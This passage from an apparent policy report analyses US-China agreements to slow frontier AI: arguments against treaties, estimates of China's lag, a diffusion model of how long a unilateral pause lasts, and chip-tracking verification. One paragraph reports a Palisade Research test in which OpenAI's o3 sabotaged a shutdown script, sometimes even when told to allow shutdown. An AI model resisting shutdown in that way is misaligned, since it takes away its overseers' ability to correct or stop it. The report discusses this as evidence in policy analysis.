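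China could retaliate without attacking anyone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that China dominates supplies of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, which American and allied manufacturers need for robots and self-driving vehicles. Graylin and Rosenwasser put China's share of rare-earth refining at about 90%.

### Pressure from other countries

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle withhold chips, memory and chipmaking machines from both American and Chinese buyers. This would probably slow frontier AI development worldwide, even if the United States opposed it. The effect would be gradual, since existing data centres would keep running.

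Scott Alexander doubts that the chipmaking countries outside the United States and China have that much freedom, and in Astral Codex Ten he describes them as client states "kept on very short leashes". Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American military support, so they would risk far more than lost sales. They would have more leverage if they acted together or backed a slowdown that many Americans already wanted.

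A coalition aimed only at China would be easier to form. Rhodium Group sees an opening for an alliance of trusted technology suppliers, because China depends on selling to the rest of the world. Countries in Southeast Asia could help by closing their data centres to Chinese AI companies. Such a coalition would be another form of denial and would not slow frontier AI development in the United States.

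Many smaller countries seem more interested in protecting their own access to AI than in slowing it down. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory advertises a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that cutting off American models teaches other governments not to rely on them. A coalition of such countries might therefore form to keep AI available.

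### The effect on a later agreement

Pressure on China could make a deal either more or less likely, because a larger American lead gives China more reason to sign and the United States less. Marsh concludes that pressure helps if China is the reluctant party and may do harm if the United States is. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether export controls are good on balance. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is more likely than China to refuse a deal, which counts against relying on pressure to get one.

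Anthropic believes that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. So far, there is only limited evidence for this. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI despite export controls, but that dialogue has not limited the pace of development. China's commerce ministry also responded with hostility when Amodei called for tighter controls.

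Marsh also expects that waiting will make a deal harder to verify, because China will be making more of its own chips and the world will contain far more compute to track. Smuggling also hides chips that inspectors would need to count. Kokotajlo's near-term policy recommendations to 80,000 Hours include tracking chips and either enforcing the export controls or repealing them. Unenforced controls can push the chip trade into smuggling while doing little to slow China down.

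## The case against seeking any agreement

Some opponents of AI arms control would keep tightening American chip controls and never trade them for a deal. Others object to any slowdown, whoever takes part. Their arguments support three separate conclusions. The first is that a global slowdown would need an agreement and governments cannot reach one. The second is that they could reach one, but it would harm whichever side kept it. The third is that nobody should want a slowdown, because speed brings more benefit than danger or because AI will advance gradually anyway. Evidence for one conclusion may not support the others. For example, if China were certain to cheat, the United States would have a reason not to sign, but fast development would be no safer.

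### A deal out of reach

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin (2026) argues that a comprehensive treaty would be futile because inspectors would have little to look for and governments tend to abandon commitments once the burdens become clear. He compares AI with climate change, where countries accepted emissions targets and later withdrew or quietly revised them. He expects a stronger temptation to abandon commitments on AI because it also brings military power.

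Voters would object too. Unlike a ban on nuclear weapons, which requires a country to give up a means of mass destruction, a limit on AI development requires it to give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and larger harvests. Koonin doubts that any administration could hold out indefinitely against doctors, farmers and software developers who wanted these things.

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), a Lawfare article, argues in part that governments would not agree on what they were promising. Even within one country, people disagree about what an "aligned" model looks like, and China has declined to sign a nonbinding blueprint on military AI. This is a good argument against a treaty that sets standards for how AI should behave, but a much weaker one against a cap on training computation, which two governments could accept without sharing any values.

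Koonin shares his main premise with treaty advocates. He writes that no jurisdiction can by itself limit what AI exists in the world, and he calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, also think a country that stops alone achieves little. They conclude that governments must negotiate, while Koonin concludes that the United States should stay ahead, build defences and require its companies to be more open with the government. Proof that China would soon overtake a country that paused would therefore support both positions equally, and both would be weaker if China were shown to slow down too.

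A treaty may be worth seeking even if it is unlikely. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A and 45% under American regulation alone. On those estimates, an attempt at a deal with a one-in-ten chance of success would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by almost three percentage points. Opponents therefore have to show that the chance of a deal is close to zero or that trying for one does damage. Lifland's proposal to resume research if talks fail would limit the damage but not remove it, because China could advance during the talks.

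Koonin does support narrow agreements on AI-designed biological and chemical weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and autonomous weapons outside human control. These agreements would hardly slow frontier AI development. He also notes that Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, reaches the opposite conclusion and calls for a rapid US-China détente built on AI arms control.

### A deal that only one side keeps

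In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, published a harsher verdict, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours limits on AI because it intends to break them. They write that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because American law would back it, but that Communist Party members would make sure nobody in China obeyed it, so only the United States would slow down.

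Dodge and Hochberg see the same pattern in China's trade agreements, and earlier in German and Soviet arms control. They add that a country that keeps a treaty stops learning about the technology it has given up, while a country that cheats keeps learning. They are equally suspicious of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. They think Beijing wants to write the rules, delay the leading country and obtain its technology. They compare the proposal with President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which shared nuclear technology for civilian use but sometimes helped weapons programmes. A few months after China's proposal, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations.

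Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, remote computing, software and expertise, and to develop AI as quickly as possible, rather than seek a treaty.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty without inspections would favour the less honest government, and advocates of a verified agreement would agree. They consider inspection impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. That would make it hard to police how people use AI, but both Plan A and the MIRI draft focus on the training of new models. Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also assumes that a few countries control the supply of chips and chipmaking tools. If the supply is concentrated enough for the United States to withhold it, inspectors should be able to count much of it. Dodge and Hochberg admit that smuggling and cloud services undermine the present controls, and these would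 hinder inspectors too.

The paper says less about the danger from American AI. It describes a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to keep advanced AI from spreading. But denying it to China would not help an American company control its own models, and developing AI as quickly as possible would leave less time to learn how.

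### The Trump administration's reasons

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. President Trump refused, telling reporters the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that the government could add guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen". A day later he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

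Trump repeated the refusal after Xi Jinping's visit. He said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026), and he compared fears about AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes. He later said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In early October he again rejected cooperation with China and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large US technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

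The administration's policy had been consistent with this view for some time. Koonin describes a June 2026 order that invites companies to share their models with federal evaluators but rules out mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership.

Trump thinks a slowdown is unnecessary, and he refuses to work with China for that reason. But his claim that the United States is leading "by a lot" is a poor argument for full speed, because a country that is far ahead can slow down for some months without being overtaken. If the lead is small, Trump has more reason to fear losing it, but less reason to be confident that the United States will win. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders at three of the leading American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, support a coordinated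 slowdown for safety, and that Trump and his allies dismiss their concerns as overblown or self-serving.

### Bargaining while ahead

Dodge and Hochberg's other explanation for China's interest in limits is that China is behind in both models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. McBride and Thierer likewise expect rivals to use American restraint to catch up or move ahead. After the summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

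How much China would gain depends on the kind of limit, even if both sides comply. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If the two countries agree to cap AI capability at the current American level, China can keep advancing until it reaches the cap, and the lead disappears. If both stop at once, the United States keeps its lead. If both continue at half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs twelve months instead of six to reach the current American level. The objection therefore applies to Plan A, which deliberately lets other countries catch up, but not to every agreement. A leading country that wants to stay ahead can ask for terms that preserve its lead.

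The leader is also most likely to get such terms while it is still ahead, because China would have less reason to accept them once it had caught up. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of the main inputs will last five to ten years, and they think it can last ten only with the right policies. If the advantage will fade, the United States should use it now to obtain inspections and good terms. Waiting would make more sense if the American lead were growing, or if the United States could use a short lead to win outright.

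A deal can serve China's interests without being bad for the United States. Dodge and Hochberg predict that Beijing would join only if it expected a comparative advantage, which by definition would put the United States at a comparative disadvantage. But if racing is dangerous enough, a treaty can improve China's relative position and still leave the United States better off than the race would have.

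### Speed and stability

A different argument against slowing down is that delay could make war more likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Governments that cannot tell what a rival has built or why tend to assume the worst, and one may strike before it falls behind. Kreps cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions.

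AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of its progress happens in private code and data. Kreps therefore thinks faster development could be safer, provided rivals can follow it. Faster development would shorten the period of uncertainty, and AGI might then help governments avoid mistakes. She imagines AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" that could simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. Governments would run separate systems but test them with common methods, so their forecasts might begin to agree.

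Kreps assumes that full AGI will arrive 15 to 30 years after 2025, between 2040 and 2055. Shortening decades of suspicion could be valuable, but there would be much less to gain if the uncertain period were nearly over. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He sees the speed itself as the danger, because competition makes developers cut corners. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

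Kreps also assumes moderate openness, including published test results and some information about each developer's compute use. She concedes that a government that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. To reduce this problem, she suggests measures such as tracking compute and auditing hardware, which are also ways to verify a slowdown. An inspected slowdown might therefore reduce uncertainty more than a secret race would. Her argument is strongest against a slow, secretive competition, which could result from failed talks or from a pause that neither side can check.

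### Gradual progress and the cost of a pause

A slowdown is less urgent if AI is not about to accelerate. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, says it is too early to pause in a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They mainly disagree about whether AI systems could improve themselves rapidly using a fixed supply of chips, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

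Erdil's forecast is a reason to postpone a pause, but not to rule out an agreement. If he is right, a pause in 2026 would probably come years before the most dangerous stage. But a 10–20% chance of such an acceleration is still high. If only a quarter of these accelerations ended in disaster, the risk of disaster within three years would be 2.5–5%. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo both want a serious plan, and agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty later.

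Others think the danger is exaggerated. McBride and Thierer cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. They wrote in January 2025, long before the Hugging Face attack and before Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser.

One can also accept that the danger is real and still oppose a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It attributes the fast pace of AI mainly to growing investment. It predicts that a pause would frighten investors, that the money would be hard to raise again, and that progress would then depend on the slower improvement of computer chips.

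Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last an extremely long time, because people will not forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares worrying about a very long stop to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

The investment argument is strongest against a sudden halt to the whole industry, but most of the proposed American rules would let companies keep serving customers. Investors might still pay less for companies whose products improved slowly, so a slowdown could well shrink the industry. That would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction only if the industry stayed too small to build superintelligence for a very long time. The essay's evidence about nervous investors covers a much shorter period.

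## How long a lead lasts when the leader stops

How much the United States can achieve by stopping alone depends on whether China would overtake it in six months or in two years. Researchers can test models to estimate the current American lead, which is how many months ago American companies had the capability that Chinese companies have now. But they cannot observe how long China would take to catch up if the United States stopped, because no leader has ever stopped, so they have to estimate it from a theory of how the follower advances.

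### The lead in months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 145. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap equals about eight months of progress at that rate.

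The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them secret, and accounts for each task's difficulty. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Anthropic model.

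The gap varies widely between tests. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The mathematics problems are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between good models, and developers can train for any public test.

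Percentage gaps between American and Chinese models are hard to interpret because they don't show how long China would need to catch up. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in the middle of the year, down from 10–15% over the previous twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

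In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which for a while seemed to have closed the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages and other front-end code. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, whose report on the model said China had caught up.

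K3 did much worse at hacking. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed reported that K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

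The gap seems to have widened since. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the latest ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. Part of the change is due to Artificial Analysis revising the ranking in late October to include harder and more private tests. The same Kimi model came fourth under the old version. Qi thinks the new tests are closer to the work that matters, such as long programming and research tasks. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

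Even a perfect test would leave some doubt about how many months China lags, because companies release models at intervals. Dating a Chinese model by the last American model it has beaten makes the lag look too long, and dating it by the next one it has yet to beat makes the lag look too short. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' results and measure the distance between them.

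Companies also have models they haven't released. A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, starts from a gap of less than two months between Kimi K2.6 and a comparable Anthropic model. Anthropic already had Mythos, a much stronger unreleased model, at the time, and counting it raises the estimate to about six months. Unreleased models matter for a pause because a country that stops still has everything its companies have built.

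Most of the estimates from 2026 fall between four and nine months. Six is a reasonable middle figure.

### Compute and what it fails to explain

The American lead in compute is much larger. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times China's total computing power, and that this was worth one to two years of progress. He also cited an Institute for Progress projection that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington also allowed the chip sales then under discussion, about twice as much.

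Anthropic's figure for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, understates the American advantage in making chips because it leaves out those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, so it overstates the American advantage in using chips.

The difference is even bigger between individual models. Epoch AI's data include a speculative estimate that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot probably used less than 1% of that for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only about two points lower.

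If compute alone determined how good models are, Chinese models would be one to two years behind American ones. The actual gap is shorter, partly because of efficiency. Epoch AI argues that companies with few chips can still do well by using them better. But Alexander sees no strong evidence that Chinese companies are more efficient than American companies, and thinks each country quickly picks up or steals most of the other's advances.

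### How methods reach the follower

Diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from leader to follower, happens in several ways, most visibly through open release. Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate was three months.

Many of the leading open models are Chinese. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models, and other developers have made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. A method that one Chinese company develops or copies can therefore reach the others quickly. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would slow the spread of such methods.

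Distillation, or copying a model's answers, probably matters more for the gap with the United States. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weakness at hacking. The American politicians and companies making this accusation have an interest in doing so, but Mowshowitz, who has no product to defend, also calls K3 "somewhat distilled".

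Hiring is probably becoming a less important way for American methods to reach China. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so fewer people will carry those methods back. It also reports that China has trained a large generation of researchers at home, so the country will have less need for people returning from the United States.

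Theft is the hardest route to measure because a successful thief leaves little evidence. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes accusations of intellectual-property theft after K3's release. Someone who stole a finished model would get all of its capability at once, whereas the other routes are gradual.

None of this measures how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, which largely determines how long a lead would last.

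### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed *a*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower's total speed is *a* + δ*G*.

When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. Its own research continues, but diffusion fades as the gap closes. The time it needs to draw level is

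ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*.

Here *G* is the gap when the leader stops, and *u* is the ratio, at that moment, of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and moves at the leader's speed until the leader stops. With *u* at 3.9, δ is about 13% a month. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4.9, about 1.59, by 0.13 gives about 12 months. The table shows the gap over that year.

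| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap, in months of progress at the old speed | Follower's speed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. If none of its progress had come from diffusion, it would have kept its old speed and caught up in six months. If diffusion had supplied half its progress, it would have needed a little over eight months.

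Scher and colleagues expect a pause to last about six months before China catches up, while the AI Futures Project expects about a year. They could both be right about the present lead and disagree only about how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. Gan's calculation doesn't show which of them is right, because it starts from the AI Futures Project's twelve months and works backwards to the diffusion that figure implies. Diffusion would have to supply 94% of Chinese progress if the present lead is four months, and 58% if it is eight.

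A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because the follower still depends on it for the rest of its progress. If the leader in the example slowed to half speed, its lead would shrink to a little over two months of progress at the old speed and then hold steady. The follower would be moving at half speed too, so one country would have slowed the global frontier by half without an agreement. But the leader would have less room for a later pause, since the follower could catch up in about seven months instead of twelve.

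In Gan's full model, the follower's research speeds up over time, but to stay ahead the leader needs to devote only about 0.86% of its compute to making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If it devotes 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

These results assume a weak follower. In the full model, at the same level of AI and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan calculates that 1.7% of the leader's compute would achieve this. Alexander's tenfold ratio would give China 10% of American compute and, by Gan's formula, about 32% of the leader's research speed. Gan also tried stronger followers that copy less and start the same six months behind. One with 27% of the leader's research speed catches up in 9.1 months, and one with 42% in 7.6. If the tenfold ratio is right, China would therefore probably catch up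 in eight to nine months.

### The chance of catastrophe with and without a pause

The model also estimates the effect of a pause during the takeoff. At full speed, the takeoff again lasts eighteen months, but half of the progress comes in the last three months because better AI speeds up research and the supply of compute doubles every six months. When the leader finishes, a follower six months behind would have made less than a third of the total progress.

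Some of the danger comes from having a capable model in use and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

Gan bases the overall level of danger on the AI Futures Project's estimate that one country developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe. The table gives the chance of catastrophe with two countries developing AI. In the first column of results, the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes the takeoff. In the second, the danger from each country continues until that country finishes its own takeoff.

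| What the countries do | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader spends 0.85% on capability and 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |
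| Leader moves compute from customers to safety, up to 25% | 57% | 99% |
| Leader gives all compute to customers for 12 months | 71% | 96% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models in research | 87% | 97% |

On the first assumption, an agreement to pause for a year lowers the risk by only two percentage points more than a pause by the leader alone, because both give the leader an extra year of safety research. A leader that pauses alone also gains chips during the pause, so it can retake the lead and finish first even after the follower catches up. The agreement becomes valuable when the pause has to last longer than the leader can sustain on its own. If both countries comply, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk to 7%, and a 36-month pause cuts it to 2.3%.

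The type of pause matters as well as its length. A leader that gave all its compute to customers for a year, and did no capability or safety research, would lose its lead and reduce the risk only from 80% to 71%.

A slower takeoff makes pauses less effective. When Gan stretched the full-speed takeoff to 36 months, the best pause by the leader alone left a 49% risk. A mutual pause of 24 months left 26%, and one of 36 months left 10%. An agreement makes more difference with this slower takeoff, though the leader could still pause alone for at most about twelve months.

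### If the first to finish cannot stop the rival

The first column makes the large assumption that once a country has AI that surpasses all human scientists, its rival's project will stop being dangerous. Gan suggests this could happen through a "defensive intervention". In practice, the winner might use its AI to sabotage or take over the rival's project, or persuade the rival to give it up. Someone who favours a unilateral pause because it avoids confrontation would still, in the end, be relying on the winner's power over the other country.

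Without that assumption, a twelve-month pause by the leader reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%. Even a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the follower resumes with less safety knowledge and goes through its own dangerous stage. This version of the model therefore gives little reason to be satisfied with any pause, with or without a treaty.

The follower's safety research then matters much more. If it learned at the leader's normal rate, the risk after the leader's twelve-month pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it kept its own slower rate but also adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would fall to 47%. The leader could offer that help without a treaty by publishing its safety findings, although the follower would have to use them. In a race, the same sharing reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the leader has had less time to learn.

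### Why some domestic rules raise the risk

Two of the rules in the table raise the global chance of catastrophe above the 80% of an unrestricted race. A cap on monthly risk raises it to 97%, and a rule that AI research may use only older models raises it to 87%. Both rules seem to help if we count only the risk from the leader's own projects, which falls from 75% to 65% under the cap and to 68% under the older-models rule.

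Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when each month is most dangerous. The follower keeps racing and nearly catches up, so two sets of extremely capable systems exist for longer. Under the cap on risk, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

A steady limit spreads the delay over the whole takeoff. The best one Gan tested gives 5% of compute to capability research, 25% to safety and 70% to customers, the same split as in one of the AI Futures Project's proposals. It lowers the risk to 41%, of which about 31 percentage points come from the follower. If the first country to finish ends the danger, slowing further increases the risk. With 0.85% of compute going to capability research, the leader takes 47 months to finish and barely stays ahead, and the risk rises to 67%. If both countries run to completion, however, 67% is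 the lowest risk in the table, because the follower has had almost four years to learn about safety.

These results complicate the AI Futures Project's view that delay is most valuable late in the takeoff. A late pause may well help a safety team most, but that is also when a rival that ignores the pause can do the most harm. The group's own cap on risk would loosen if China came too close, whereas Gan's stays the same whatever the follower does. The 97% figure is therefore a reason to avoid a fixed cap, and a government that watched its rival and adjusted its cap could avoid some of the danger.

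Part of the benefit requires no slowdown. If the leader raised its safety share from 5% to 25% by taking compute from its customers, and continued its other research at full speed, the risk would fall to 57%. This reduction is more than half of what the best steady limit achieves, but it almost disappears if the follower still poses a danger after the leader has finished.

### How much longer the leader could pause

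The leader can pause for longer by slowing the follower's research or by giving it less to copy. In the example of a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, small cuts to either work equally well, and a 10% cut adds about 0.6 months to the pause.

Larger changes lengthen the possible pause and lower the risk. If restrictions on chips halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, the leader could pause for 13.4 months instead of 12.0, and the risk after its longest pause would be 24% instead of 29%. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would have about the same effect. Halving diffusion would allow a pause of 15.2 months and lower the risk to 18%. About four points of that reduction come directly from the follower's slower progress, and about seven from the longer pause.

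This supports better security at American companies, but the model leaves out the cost of each measure and its chance of success. Halving diffusion might be much harder than halving the growth of Chinese compute. The model also uses monthly averages to represent diffusion as a steady flow, so it does not account for the theft of a frontier model, which could close the whole gap in a day.

Even perfect security that cut off all diffusion at the start of a pause would give the leader only about 20 months, according to Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing. That might be enough for Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two, but it is far less than the five or ten years that supporters of a treaty want.

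### What measurement could settle

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not a forecast. In the model, the follower races no matter what the leader does, and neither country changes its investment in chips when the leader slows down. The probabilities are best used to compare policies under the same assumptions.

Better measurement could narrow the range of some of the assumptions. Private tests of unreleased models would give a more accurate estimate of the lead, and counts of chips would show how much compute each country has for research. Outside experts could examine how much safety research Chinese companies do, though they would need access to the companies' unpublished work.

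The most useful number to estimate is the share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion. Qi notes that American companies are now trying to reduce diffusion, so researchers could watch whether Chinese progress slows as copying becomes harder. The gap has widened recently, which is consistent with such a slowdown. It could also have widened because American companies are using their own AI to speed up research, which is the explanation Qi prefers, or because the ranking includes new tests. To separate these causes, analysts would need to give the same private tests to Chinese models released before and after the crackdown on copying, and compare companies that had relied heavily on American models with companies that had not.

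Before these systems are built, no one can measure how likely a catastrophe is, how much a year of safety research would reduce the danger, or whether the first country to finish could make its rival's AI safe. The assumption made about that last question changes the result of a twelve-month unilateral pause from 29% to 94%, a much larger change than any plausible error in the length of the lead would cause.

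## Whether an agreement can be checked and how long it would hold

A pause of more than about a year would require both the United States and China to stop, and neither government is likely to stop for long on the other's word. Each would want to know that the other had no forbidden project under way, and to learn of any such project early enough to respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that governments could probably check many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they wanted an agreement enough to let inspectors in. To last, an agreement would also have to stay in both countries' interest as chips and methods improve, which may be harder than checking it.

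### Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI depends on it. Inspectors would have to confirm that their count included every large stock of chips, and that the counted chips were used only for purposes the agreement allowed.

Each government would first declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would compare the declarations with the production and sales records of the few companies that design and make such chips, then visit the data centres to count the chips. After that, inspectors would track every new chip from the factory to an approved site.

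Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. A cheating country would probably spread a training run over many small sites, which are harder to spot than a large one, but the chips would still have come from a handful of factories. Export controls make the chips easier to count because they leave fewer countries with large stocks of them.

Inspectors would then have to check that the chips stayed where they were. They could start at once with cameras and repeat visits. A less intrusive method would have each chip reply to servers in several known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply to a server proves the chip is near that server. But the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Chips probably need better protection against tampering before one government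 could rely on this method to monitor another.

### Checking what the chips do

An operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors check that the jobs are genuine and that together they account for nearly all the available chip-hours. The unexplained share has to be small. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so if 1% of them were unexplained, the site could have carried out the whole run.

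To test the log, inspectors can repeat some of the jobs and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design in which inspectors would choose the jobs at random from records that the operator could no longer change. A small sample is enough to catch large-scale cheating. If inspectors repeat 1% of the jobs, an operator who has falsified 500 records has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. The repeats would have to run in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak a company's secrets, and that requirement is harder to meet.

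Another method makes forbidden training impractical. Chips training a model together have to exchange large volumes of data constantly, while chips answering questions need to send out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips and only very slow links to the outside. This would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. A more ambitious approach would attach to each chip a tamper-proof processor that could compare the chip's memory with the job in the log. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

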